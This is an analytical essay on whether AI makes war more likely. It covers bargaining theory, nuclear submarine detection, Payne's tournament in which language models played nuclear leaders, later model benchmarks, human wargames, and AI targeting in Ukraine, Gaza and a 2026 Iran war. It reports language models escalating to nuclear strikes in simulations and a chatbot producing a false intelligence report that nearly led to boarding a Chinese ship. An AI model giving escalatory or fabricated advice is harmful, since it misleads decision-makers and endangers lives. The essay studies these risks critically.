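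The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when nobody knows how far a rival has got. Governments can count missiles, but much AI progress is hidden in data, code and private computing centres. As a precedent, Kreps cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that fast progress would be safer than slow progress if rivals could see it.

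Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a race cut corners on safety and security. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. On Brundage's timeline, the uncertain period that worries her would be short, but governments would have very little time to agree on ways to observe each other's progress.

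Kreps accepts that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress while its rival hides its own. Her argument requires openness, which is therefore least likely in a close race. In the bargaining model, a fast shift in power also makes an early attack attractive, so progress that is both rapid and hidden seems the most dangerous.

### Threats to nuclear forces

An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns that AI could combine data from so many sensors that governments start to doubt whether the missiles and submarines they keep for retaliation are safe. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported the same worry from experts convened by RAND, an American research organisation.

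A government that feared losing its missiles might launch them first. The last row of the bargaining table shows a milder version of this problem, in which striking first raises the attacker's chance of winning by 15 points. No settlement then satisfies both sides, even though they agree about the odds and would lose as much from war as before. A strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons would also spare the attacker from retaliation, which is the main harm it would expect from such a war.

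As an illustration rather than a prediction, Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, so that a century of progress takes a decade. Before the last of the twelve planned US Columbia-class missile submarines was first deployed, the science would already be fifty years past the level expected when that submarine retires. Faster research would presumably also produce quieter submarines and better decoys.

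Fearon doubts that AI could ever make a disarming strike reliable. The task is extremely complex, nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. An attacker also has to find practically everything. If AI located each of ten submarines with a probability of 95%, and each search were independent of the others, the chance of locating all ten would be:

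**0.95¹⁰ = 60%**

To have a 99% chance of finding all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance of finding each one. It would then have to sink them almost simultaneously.

Treating the detection of each submarine as independent makes the defender look safer than it is. Submarines of one class make similar sounds, so a sensor that can detect one can probably detect the others. If a country has only one submarine on patrol, as Britain usually does, it has no other at sea to rely on if that one is found.

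Fearon's argument about whether a strike would succeed is persuasive, but a frightened government could still cause a disaster by putting its missiles on higher alert or letting local commanders launch them. Both steps would make an accidental or mistaken launch more likely. Deception could reduce the fear, and *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) advises the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit deception. The median participant in the 2024 nuclear survey, by contrast, expected easier detection of submarines to make no difference to the risk.

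### Leaders misled by AI advice

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst had asked a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public data with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated as routine.

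Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered the mistake. One of CNN's anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The search that followed angered China but did not lead to war.

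The Yinhe case also shows that intelligence agencies make this kind of error without AI. AI advice raises the risk ratio above 1 only if it causes more dangerous errors than the human work it replaces. It could do so even if each report were as reliable as before, because, as another of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." An analyst who writes ten times as many reports with the same error rate will produce ten times as many false ones, unless the number of people checking them also grows.

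Errors also accumulate when one AI system uses another's output. Kreps thinks AI systems make up facts less often than they used to, but warns that such errors could drive escalation if people trust them and they compound through a chain of decisions. If a recommendation depends on five steps and each is right 98% of the time, all five are right about 90% of the time.

The usual reply is that people still decide. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI won't start a nuclear war any time soon. Human control is reassuring if the worry is a machine launching missiles by itself, but much less so if the worry is people acting on bad information. In the case of the Chinese ship, people made every decision and nearly boarded it because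 they believed the report. Human control did help, since people also stopped the operation, but only at the last moment.

### RAND's six pathways

In 2025 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists carried an article that reviewed most of these dangers together, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Its authors were Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak. RAND, where all four work, lists the pathways in its summary of the article:

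- AI gives a state such an advantage that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- Leaders attack to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage.
- AI lowers the human and material costs of war.
- Economic and social upheaval tempts leaders to direct public anger at a foreign enemy.
- AI takes a military action that nobody intended.
- AI gives leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice.

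AI could lead to war through social upheaval only if it caused serious hardship and a leader thought a war would be popular. The opponent would also have to look easy to beat, since a defeat would leave the leader in even more trouble. These conditions make social upheaval a poor explanation for a war between nuclear powers.

Burdette and his co-authors conclude that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons deter aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection.

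Their conclusion is compatible with a risk ratio well above 1. Suppose the chance of a great-power war in a decade is 10% without AI and 12% with it. AI is then unlikely to cause a war, because it adds only two percentage points, but it still raises the risk by a fifth. The word "directly" also means that the conclusion doesn't rule out AI helping to cause a war that starts for other reasons.

Restraints such as nuclear deterrence and crisis management have probably helped to prevent great-power wars since 1945, but AI could weaken them in several ways. If it shortens the time for decisions, leaders will have less opportunity to manage a crisis, and if it threatens nuclear submarines, deterrence will be less secure. The past success of these restraints is therefore a less reliable guide to the risk of war if AI changes a great deal.

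### How AI could make war less likely

Better information is the most general reason to expect AI to prevent wars. CSIS argues that algorithms that reduce uncertainty about a rival's forces and intentions are likely to support deterrence. In the bargaining model, A and B could not agree when each would lose 2 by fighting and A put its chance of winning at 0.6 while B put A's chance at 0.5. If AI led both to estimate 0.55, they would both prefer any split that gave A between 53 and 57 to war, so better information would have offset the effect of smaller losses from fighting.

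RAND's 2018 study also suggested, according to Army Technology, that AI could improve nuclear stability in the long term by making intelligence more accurate and leaders less likely to misread their rivals. Kreps imagines rival governments using AGI to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might play out. They might come to expect similar consequences even if they distrusted each other's intentions.

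This benefit requires the two sides' estimates to move closer together. If each government has its own secret system, trained on its own data and tested against its own war plans, both may become more confident while their estimates move apart. Secrecy about the AI itself could have the same effect. If A had a powerful new system that B did not know about, A might put its own chance of winning at 0.75 while B still put A's chance at 0.5. Even if war cost each side 10, A would then demand at least 65 and B would concede at most 60. A could reveal the system, but B might then find a way to counter it.

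AI could also strengthen defence. Drones that can stop an invasion increase an attacker's likely losses and reduce the advantage of striking first. Both effects make a deal easier to reach. Kavanagh's argument about small states supports this for ground wars, though not for long-range strikes.

The same invention might encourage war if an aggressor has it and prevent war if a defender does. The RAND dissertation recommends that the United States use technology to improve its chances in a war and make mobilisation cheaper. A defender that can send forces quickly is more likely to keep its promise to protect an ally, and an attacker that believes the promise is less likely to attack. However, rivals often can't tell whether a weapon is meant for attack or defence, so a defensive build-up can look like preparation for an attack.

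Finally, a government may find it easier to ignore the loss of a machine than the death of a crew. Losing a drone leaves no grieving families, so it should create less public pressure for revenge.

But governments may take more risks with machines for the same reason. If unmanned patrols led to three times as many hostile encounters, and each were half as likely to lead to war, the total risk would rise by 50%. The total risk would fall only if the risk per encounter fell by a larger factor than the number of encounters rose.

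### Direction and size of the effect

Lower costs of attack, fear of a shift in power, threats to nuclear forces and accidental fighting at machine speed tend to push the risk ratio above 1. Stronger defence and information that brings rivals' estimates closer together tend to push it below 1. The use of unmanned forces and AI advice could each push it either way, and the effect of AI advice depends on whether it is better than the advice it replaces.

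None of these authors estimates the ratio from evidence. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an online essay about powerful AI in general rather than autonomous weapons, comes closest to giving a figure. It suggests that, before looking at any details, one might think AI is as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold.

This sounds neutral, but the average of the two possible ratios is far above 1:

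**(10 + 0.1) / 2 = 5.05**

The nuclear experts' median forecast implies a risk of about 0.25% a year that nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people. A tenfold cut would lower that risk by 0.225 percentage points, while a tenfold increase would raise it by 2.25. The factor of ten is illustrative, but the asymmetry also holds for smaller factors. If AI were equally likely to double the risk or halve it, the expected risk would rise by 25%. Someone who has no idea whether AI makes war more or less likely should therefore still expect it to add some risk, provided they consider proportionally equal increases and decreases equally likely.

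The bargaining model can't supply the number either, because the effect of AI lowering the cost of war depends on how many disputes are already close to war. Suppose the disagreement between the two sides is spread evenly from 0 to 25 across many disputes, and the combined cost of war is 20. War then breaks out in the 20% of disputes where the disagreement is above 20. If AI cuts the cost by a tenth, to 18, the share rises to 28%, a risk ratio of 1.4. If no disagreement were larger than 15, the same cut would cause no wars.

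Nuclear powers are probably closer to the second case. The destruction they could inflict on each other far outweighs the value of almost any territory they dispute, and replacing soldiers with machines does little to reduce that destruction. Using machines instead of soldiers should therefore raise the risk ratio more for wars between states without nuclear weapons. Accidents, bad information and doubts about the survival of nuclear forces are more serious concerns for a war between the United States and China.

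## Wargames, simulated crises and opinion experiments

In an experiment, a researcher can keep a crisis the same and change only the technology, which nobody can do with real wars. Some experiments on AI and war have language models play national leaders. Others have people play out a crisis with drones or autonomous forces, or ask members of the public whether they would support an attack. A good experiment can show whether a change makes escalation more or less common in the situation it sets up, but not how often such situations arise.

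### Payne's nuclear crisis tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. By his count, the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21.

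The two countries were fictional but resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and a small army, and the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each model also received a leader's personality. One leader was cautious and worried about his image, while the other was unpredictable and willing to take risks.

Each turn went as follows:

1. Both models assessed the situation and predicted what the opponent would do.
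2. Each announced an action in public and chose a real one, which could be different.
3. The program revealed both choices at once and moved territory towards the side that had escalated further.

The models chose from 30 actions. Payne gave each action a number that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. All-out conventional war was 100, and a limited nuclear strike on a military target was 450. The bigger the gap between the two sides' numbers, the more territory changed hands. A side that led by five points won outright. Nine games had a limit of 40 turns and no other deadline. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

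Payne added accidents to imitate the confusion of a real crisis. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling (125) or anything above it, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing the choice with an action one to three steps higher. The opponent saw the action but did not learn that it was an accident.

According to Payne, 95% of the games reached tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, and 76% reached threats against cities. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less severe choices. No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Their mildest action, returning forces to their starting positions, made up about 7% of all choices.

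Nuclear escalation usually did not make an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level actions, including signals and threats. For actions at 450 or above, the paper's two counts give rates of 14% and 18%.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with and without a deadline. Without one, it reached 450 in only 17% of games and lost all four it played against other models. With one, it reached 450 every time and won six of its eight games. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including one about an imminent nuclear attack and one about a plot to overthrow the government, so Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

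### What the 95% counts

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the 95% figure for nuclear signalling in its headline and for nuclear use in a quotation from Payne. The paper reports both results: both sides sent at least a nuclear signal in 95% of games, and at least one side took an action numbered 450 or higher in 95% of games.

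The second of these, Payne's measure of tactical nuclear use, includes some actions in which nobody fires a weapon. The actions at 850 and 950 are threats to attack cities. Three times in the tournament, a player made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three separate games, and none of those games went on to a nuclear strike, the share of games with actual use would be 17 of 21, or 81%.

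Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical nuclear use at about 75%. This is probably the share of players rather than games, since each game has two players and Payne's results for the three models add up to 32 of 42 players, or 76%. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts single actions instead and finds that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or anything more severe in at most 11% of its actions.

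| What is counted | Share at 450 or above |
|---|---|
| Games in which at least one side did it | 95% |
| Players who did it at least once in a game | 76% |
| Actions by the most aggressive model | At most 11% |

The figure for games is so much higher because a game contains many choices. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be:

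**1 − 0.98³¹ = 47%**

If the choices in a game were independent, a 9% chance per choice would give a rate of about 95% per game. They were not independent, but the calculation shows that a longer game would have produced a higher rate even if the models had been no more aggressive.

### Whether the rules rewarded escalation

A senior RAND researcher asked whether the design of Payne's simulation itself encouraged escalation, according to *AI goes nuclear war game study raises hard questions about machine judgment* (2026). There is good reason to think it did, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and territory decided who won. A model that made a concession while its opponent attacked would lose territory. A player could also win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, since the game counted the result as mutual destruction only if both sides launched in the same turn.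 These rules make the models' refusal to make concessions less surprising. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against a rival when it held back.

Some of the stories also pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. In the one about an imminent attack, the instructions read: "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, in this story. In another, the models were told that they had to consider all options if the alternative was the destruction of their government.

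In his paper, Payne answers a related criticism, that the Cold War setting led the models to act out a familiar script. He points out that the three models behaved very differently even though they all had the same countries, leaders and stories, and each played both sides. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over alliances, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

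This shows that the rules did not force every model to escalate. They could still have encouraged escalation, since a scoring system can push every player in the same direction and still leave differences between them. To measure how much the rules encouraged it, Payne would have to run the same models with a different scoring system, such as one in which any nuclear strike counts as a defeat for both sides.

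The LessWrong post objects to the accidents, which caused two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war. In one of those two, GPT-5.2 had chosen several strikes on military targets (725), and the program changed this to an attack on cities. Including accidents is reasonable because they happen in real crises. But Payne chose how often they occurred, and the two wars they caused are poor evidence of what a model would recommend.

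Panda and Reddie (2026) make a broader objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Ankit Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie is a wargaming expert at Berkeley. They argue that wargames are meant to study human judgement, so a game without people provides data only about language models. They also suggest that the models escalate because of the texts they are trained on. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than how to accept a defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings that never become training data.

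Their objection is a strong reason not to use Payne's results to predict how human leaders would behave. It matters less for studying what happens when leaders take advice from a language model, because the model's own tendencies are then part of what we want to know.

### Tests with other models and options

An earlier experiment, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had five models play eight invented countries in three scenarios. Most of the models escalated too, and some entered arms races, but these rarely ended in nuclear use, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

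Neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues had people play the games their models played. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, in the newsletter skyresearch, contrasts Payne's study with one in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that the models can be more aggressive and that their answers change with the scenario. Lamparth's experiment had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than Payne's models did.

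Jensen and colleagues, of CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models separate questions about 76 crises, with no opponent, score or sequence of turns. Each crisis had a real nuclear-armed state as the decision-maker, and the model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They asked each question five times and shuffled the options every time. They also asked about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and collected about 380,000 answers in total.

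Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about these crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It reached 450 in every one of Payne's games with deadlines, but here it recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. A difference between models can't explain that gap. Part of it arises because Payne's figure counts whole games and this one counts single answers, but the different rules and stories probably account for much of it.

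In some versions of the questions, Jensen and colleagues also said that the crisis threatened the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose with this wording by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

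The choice of country mattered more. Averaged over the models, the share was 31% when North Korea was making the decision, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences may reflect the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a model that took account of this would recommend nuclear threats more often for Pakistan than for a country with a different policy.

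Individual models also often gave different answers when asked the same question again. They gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the questions about escalation. They recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others on 24% of the questions. A government that asked a model only once could therefore receive a nuclear recommendation that it would not have received if it had asked again.

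The list of options may also have distorted the answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions on escalation, models chose it in 12 of 64 cases. Across all the topics, models that chose it proposed 40 alternatives, usually combining listed options or attaching conditions to one. Only one alternative included a nuclear element.

These results are better evidence than Payne's of what a model recommends when its choices aren't scored, but weaker evidence of what happens in a long confrontation, where each side's threats change the other's next decision. They also include no human answers for comparison, so they don't show whether the models are more or less aggressive than the officials they might advise.

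### Launch authority and advice

In Payne's tournament the models command nuclear weapons, which no government is known to have allowed. An AI Frontiers article argues that none will. A 2024 US law calls for keeping a person in the loop for nuclear decisions, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. The article also argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to hand over the most important choice of their lives, or even to follow a machine's advice when they disagree with it. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control, with North Korea and Israel the exceptions.

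Payne acknowledged to the news site Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). But he is concerned that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, and that they will do so more as they improve. Axios adds that the US military used Claude during the January raid against Nicolás Maduro.

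This reply is reasonable, but it means the experiment would need to show how leaders respond to a model's advice, and no model in Payne's tournament advised a person. If leaders usually rejected aggressive recommendations, a model that escalated in every game might have little effect on the risk of war, but even a model that rarely recommended force could matter if leaders accepted the recommendation because they had little time.

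### Human wargames with drones and autonomous forces

Wargames with human players are closer to how governments decide. The players bring professional experience, argue with their colleagues and can explain their reasons afterwards. But the games take a lot of time, so researchers can run only a few.

The 2020 RAND report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* used a wargame to examine how AI and autonomous systems might affect conventional crises. The players commanded both crewed and autonomous forces and could change how much freedom the machines had. Some used these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones.

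RAND's game shows one way fighting at machine speed could escalate out of control. But it cannot establish that autonomous forces make this more likely, because no similar group of players faced the same crisis with crewed forces alone. People also misread signals and escalate by mistake when no machine is involved.

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran different versions of the same crisis. Groups of national security professionals had to respond after an opponent shot down either a remotely piloted drone or a crewed aircraft, depending on the game. Groups that had lost a drone responded with more restraint, and a separate survey experiment supported the result. This fits the argument that a government is under less pressure to retaliate when nobody has died.

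With so few groups, chance can easily produce a large difference. Suppose seven out of ten groups retaliate with force after losing a crewed aircraft, but only three out of ten do after losing a drone. If the type of aircraft made no difference, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would still occur about 18% of the time. Players' explanations for their decisions are therefore an important part of the evidence.

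Lin-Greenberg's games begin after the aircraft has been lost, so they measure only the response to the loss, not whether governments put drones in danger more often than crewed aircraft. People control the drones in the games, so the games also don't test how a government responds when an autonomous weapon fires by mistake.

### Public support for using force

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of the same story and compare their answers. One group might read about a military operation with ground troops and another about the same operation with drones. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in support for the operation is probably due to the use of drones instead of troops.

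For *Prone to Drone*, Shelby ran a series of opinion experiments at Purdue University. Participants saw drones as less risky than ground forces and were more willing to support military action that used drones. These results fit the argument that machines make war easier to start because fewer soldiers die.

Drones probably have their largest advantage when compared with ground troops. A government that already relies on air strikes and missiles puts few of its own people in danger, so drones change less for it. Walsh and Schulzke also tested the argument in several survey experiments on Americans. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, they describe the effects of drones as important but nuanced.

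*Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a RAND dissertation, found that the use of robots made no significant difference to Russian respondents' support for an intervention. Moral arguments influenced their answers the most. This suggests that, in the scenario they read, the reasons for fighting mattered more to them than who or what would fight.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that there is no effect. In a survey with 500 people in each group, about half of whom support the intervention, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the survey would usually fail to detect a real effect of three points. Three points could matter to a government that was unsure of its support, but would be unlikely to decide a war between great powers.

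The studies also involve different countries and different weapons. Shelby's participants judged human-controlled drones. Americans tend to dislike autonomous weapons even when an operation is otherwise identical, which could offset some of the support gained by keeping soldiers safe. Russians may think differently about both autonomous weapons and soldiers' safety, and it is unclear how much their opinion restrains their government.

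We cannot infer from the change in support how many more wars there would be. If drones raised public support for an intervention from 40% to 50%, support would be a quarter higher, but the number of wars might not change. A president who needed a majority might now go ahead, while one who feared nuclear retaliation would still refuse. Most of these scenarios also describe a distant intervention rather than a war between nuclear powers.

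### From a game to a probability of war

To estimate a risk ratio from a game, we need to know how often it escalates with AI and without it. Payne's 95% gives only the first rate. The ratio would be 4.75 (95/20) if human players had used nuclear weapons in 20% of the same games, but only 1.19 if they had used them in 80%. The rules rewarded any player for escalating, so a high human rate is possible.

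The ratio would be smaller if AI only gave advice. Suppose leaders let a model decide the outcome in one game out of ten and behave as they would have without it in the other nine. If the human rate is 20%, the combined rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 95% = 27.5%, and the ratio falls from 4.75 to 1.38.

| Human rate of nuclear use in the same game | Ratio if AI is in command | Ratio if AI decides one game in ten |
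|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.75 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 1.09 |
| 80% | 1.19 | 1.02 |

These human rates are invented, and the table shows how little the 95% tells us without a real one.

A ratio from a game also applies only to crises that resemble the game. Let g be this ratio, and let s be the share of the risk of war without AI that comes from such crises. If AI has no effect on other crises, or on how often crises occur, the overall risk ratio is:

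**r = 1 + s × (g − 1)**

If AI doubles the chance of war in crises that account for a tenth of the risk, r is 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1. If those crises account for half the risk, r is 1.5. If drones instead halve the chance of war in crises that account for a tenth of the risk, r is 0.95.

Experiments can estimate the ratio of the escalation rate with AI to the rate without it better than they can estimate a probability, because some of their artificial features affect both rates. Players know that nobody will die, which may make them more willing to escalate. If this doubles both rates, the ratio stays the same. This no longer holds when the rates are already high, because a rate can't exceed 100%. If players escalate in 80% of games without AI, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, however dangerous the AI's advice is.

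Payne's games also begin with the two countries already in a serious confrontation, whereas real leaders may settle a dispute long before that point. An experiment could instead start with an ordinary dispute and let the players avoid a crisis. To estimate g for AI advice, researchers would have to put similar teams of officials through that dispute with and without an AI adviser, enough times to separate the adviser's effect from chance. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying people and models together in this way, and collecting experts' answers to the questions they gave the models.

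## What real conflicts show about autonomous weapons and escalation

Real wars have no controlled comparison, so evidence of AI's effect has to come from the order of events and from what leaders knew and expected when they made decisions.

Minutes of leaders' meetings could show that a war would not have begun without autonomous weapons, for example if a president approved an attack only after generals promised that machines would do the fighting. Autonomy escalated a war if something a machine did or recommended brought in another state or led to a more dangerous kind of attack. If the war would have begun and escalated anyway, AI changed only how the two sides fought.

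### Ukraine

Autonomous weapons are very unlikely to have helped start Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion began in February 2022, three years before Russia reportedly fielded the V2U drone.

Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. But a person steers most of them by video link. In one common design, the pilot chooses a target and software guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, so jamming the radio no longer stops the attack. The Pentagon would call such a drone semi-autonomous.

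It is much harder to confirm that a drone chose its own target. The wreckage of a V2U can show that it carried a camera and a powerful computer, but it may not show whether an operator picked the target on that flight. The computer's logs or the crew's written instructions would be better evidence.

Autonomous targeting also still works poorly when the enemy is hidden. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026).

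The clearest case in which drones might have widened the war in Ukraine came in September 2025, when about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace and NATO aircraft shot some down. Poland called the incursion deliberate, while Russia denied aiming at Polish territory. The incident would count as escalation by a machine only if a navigation fault, rather than a Russian planner, sent the drones there. Poland consulted its allies, and the fighting did not spread.

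Drones may also have prolonged the war. Ukraine had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia, and cheap drones helped it keep fighting. They may have prevented a quick Russian victory, but a longer war also leaves more time in which NATO could be drawn in.

### Gaza

The war in Gaza began when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Hamas used small drones to disable cameras and remote-controlled guns on the border, but people planned the attack and flew the drones. Hamas is an armed group, not a state, so the war is also not an interstate war. It is relevant here mainly for what it suggests about human approval of targets that software proposes.

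The Israeli army has acknowledged using a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to produce targets quickly. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers, who said that a second program, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. By their account, the army knew that about one in ten of these people had been marked by mistake, and officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

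If the officers are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. A person still approved each attack, but could hardly have found most of the errors at that pace. Neither program is an autonomous weapon, because people ordered and carried out the strikes.

AI could have made the bombing longer or heavier. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said that its analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while a machine produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. At that rate, an army can keep bombing when it would once have run out of targets. But Israel's leaders might have kept bombing without AI, using less precise intelligence. To find out, we would need records of whether a shortage of targets limited earlier campaigns.

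### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had the system. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

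Maven's image software draws a yellow box around a possible target in drone or satellite footage, and an analyst checks the label. The program then compares the available aircraft and missiles by time, distance and fuel. A user chooses one and orders the attack.

US officials have confirmed that they used Maven and other AI tools in the Iran war. Press reports describe Claude, which runs inside Maven, ranking targets and drafting legal justifications. But Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned in March that much about how Maven was used there remained unclear.

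Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, RTÉ reported. By that account, Maven is a decision-support system, but his statement doesn't establish how carefully people checked its proposals. In an earlier exercise, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people had to review 1,000 targets in a day, each would have less than half an hour per target, even without sleep. Central Command, which ran the campaign, may have had many more reviewers, and it had prepared many of its targets before the war.

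### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound.

The Pentagon has not published its full investigation, but Bloomberg described the findings based on officials' accounts. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Trump administration then ordered an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time for checks. Some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir said that it was not responsible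 for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. He argued that AI might have prevented the mistake by comparing old and new satellite images. His account is compatible with Bloomberg's because people supplied the false information, and misplaced trust in the software may have made them less likely to correct it.

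This kind of error is more serious when the strike hits a great power. In 1999, well before Maven, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its maps and databases showed the building in the wrong place. Three Chinese journalists died, and the crisis that followed did not lead to war. As with false intelligence reports, AI could make such mistakes more frequent simply by increasing the number of targets.

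### AI's part in starting and widening the Iran war

Maven could have helped start the war if Trump or his advisers chose to attack because they expected it to cripple Iran's forces within days. Planning documents or later testimony could show whether they did. Klare and CSIS describe how AI sped up the bombing but don't explain why Trump ordered it. The United States and Israel had already bombed Iran in June 2025, so they had reasons to attack that did not depend on the speed of this campaign.

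AI came closest to widening the war when a chatbot's false report nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship, but the incident shows only a possible route to escalation.

Iran's drones carried the fighting to other countries. On 1 March, one of them killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Soldiers had earlier seen intelligence that the post was on an Iranian target list. This suggests that people chose the target in advance, in which case the drone widened the war without being an autonomous weapon.

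### The Autonomous Warfare Commands

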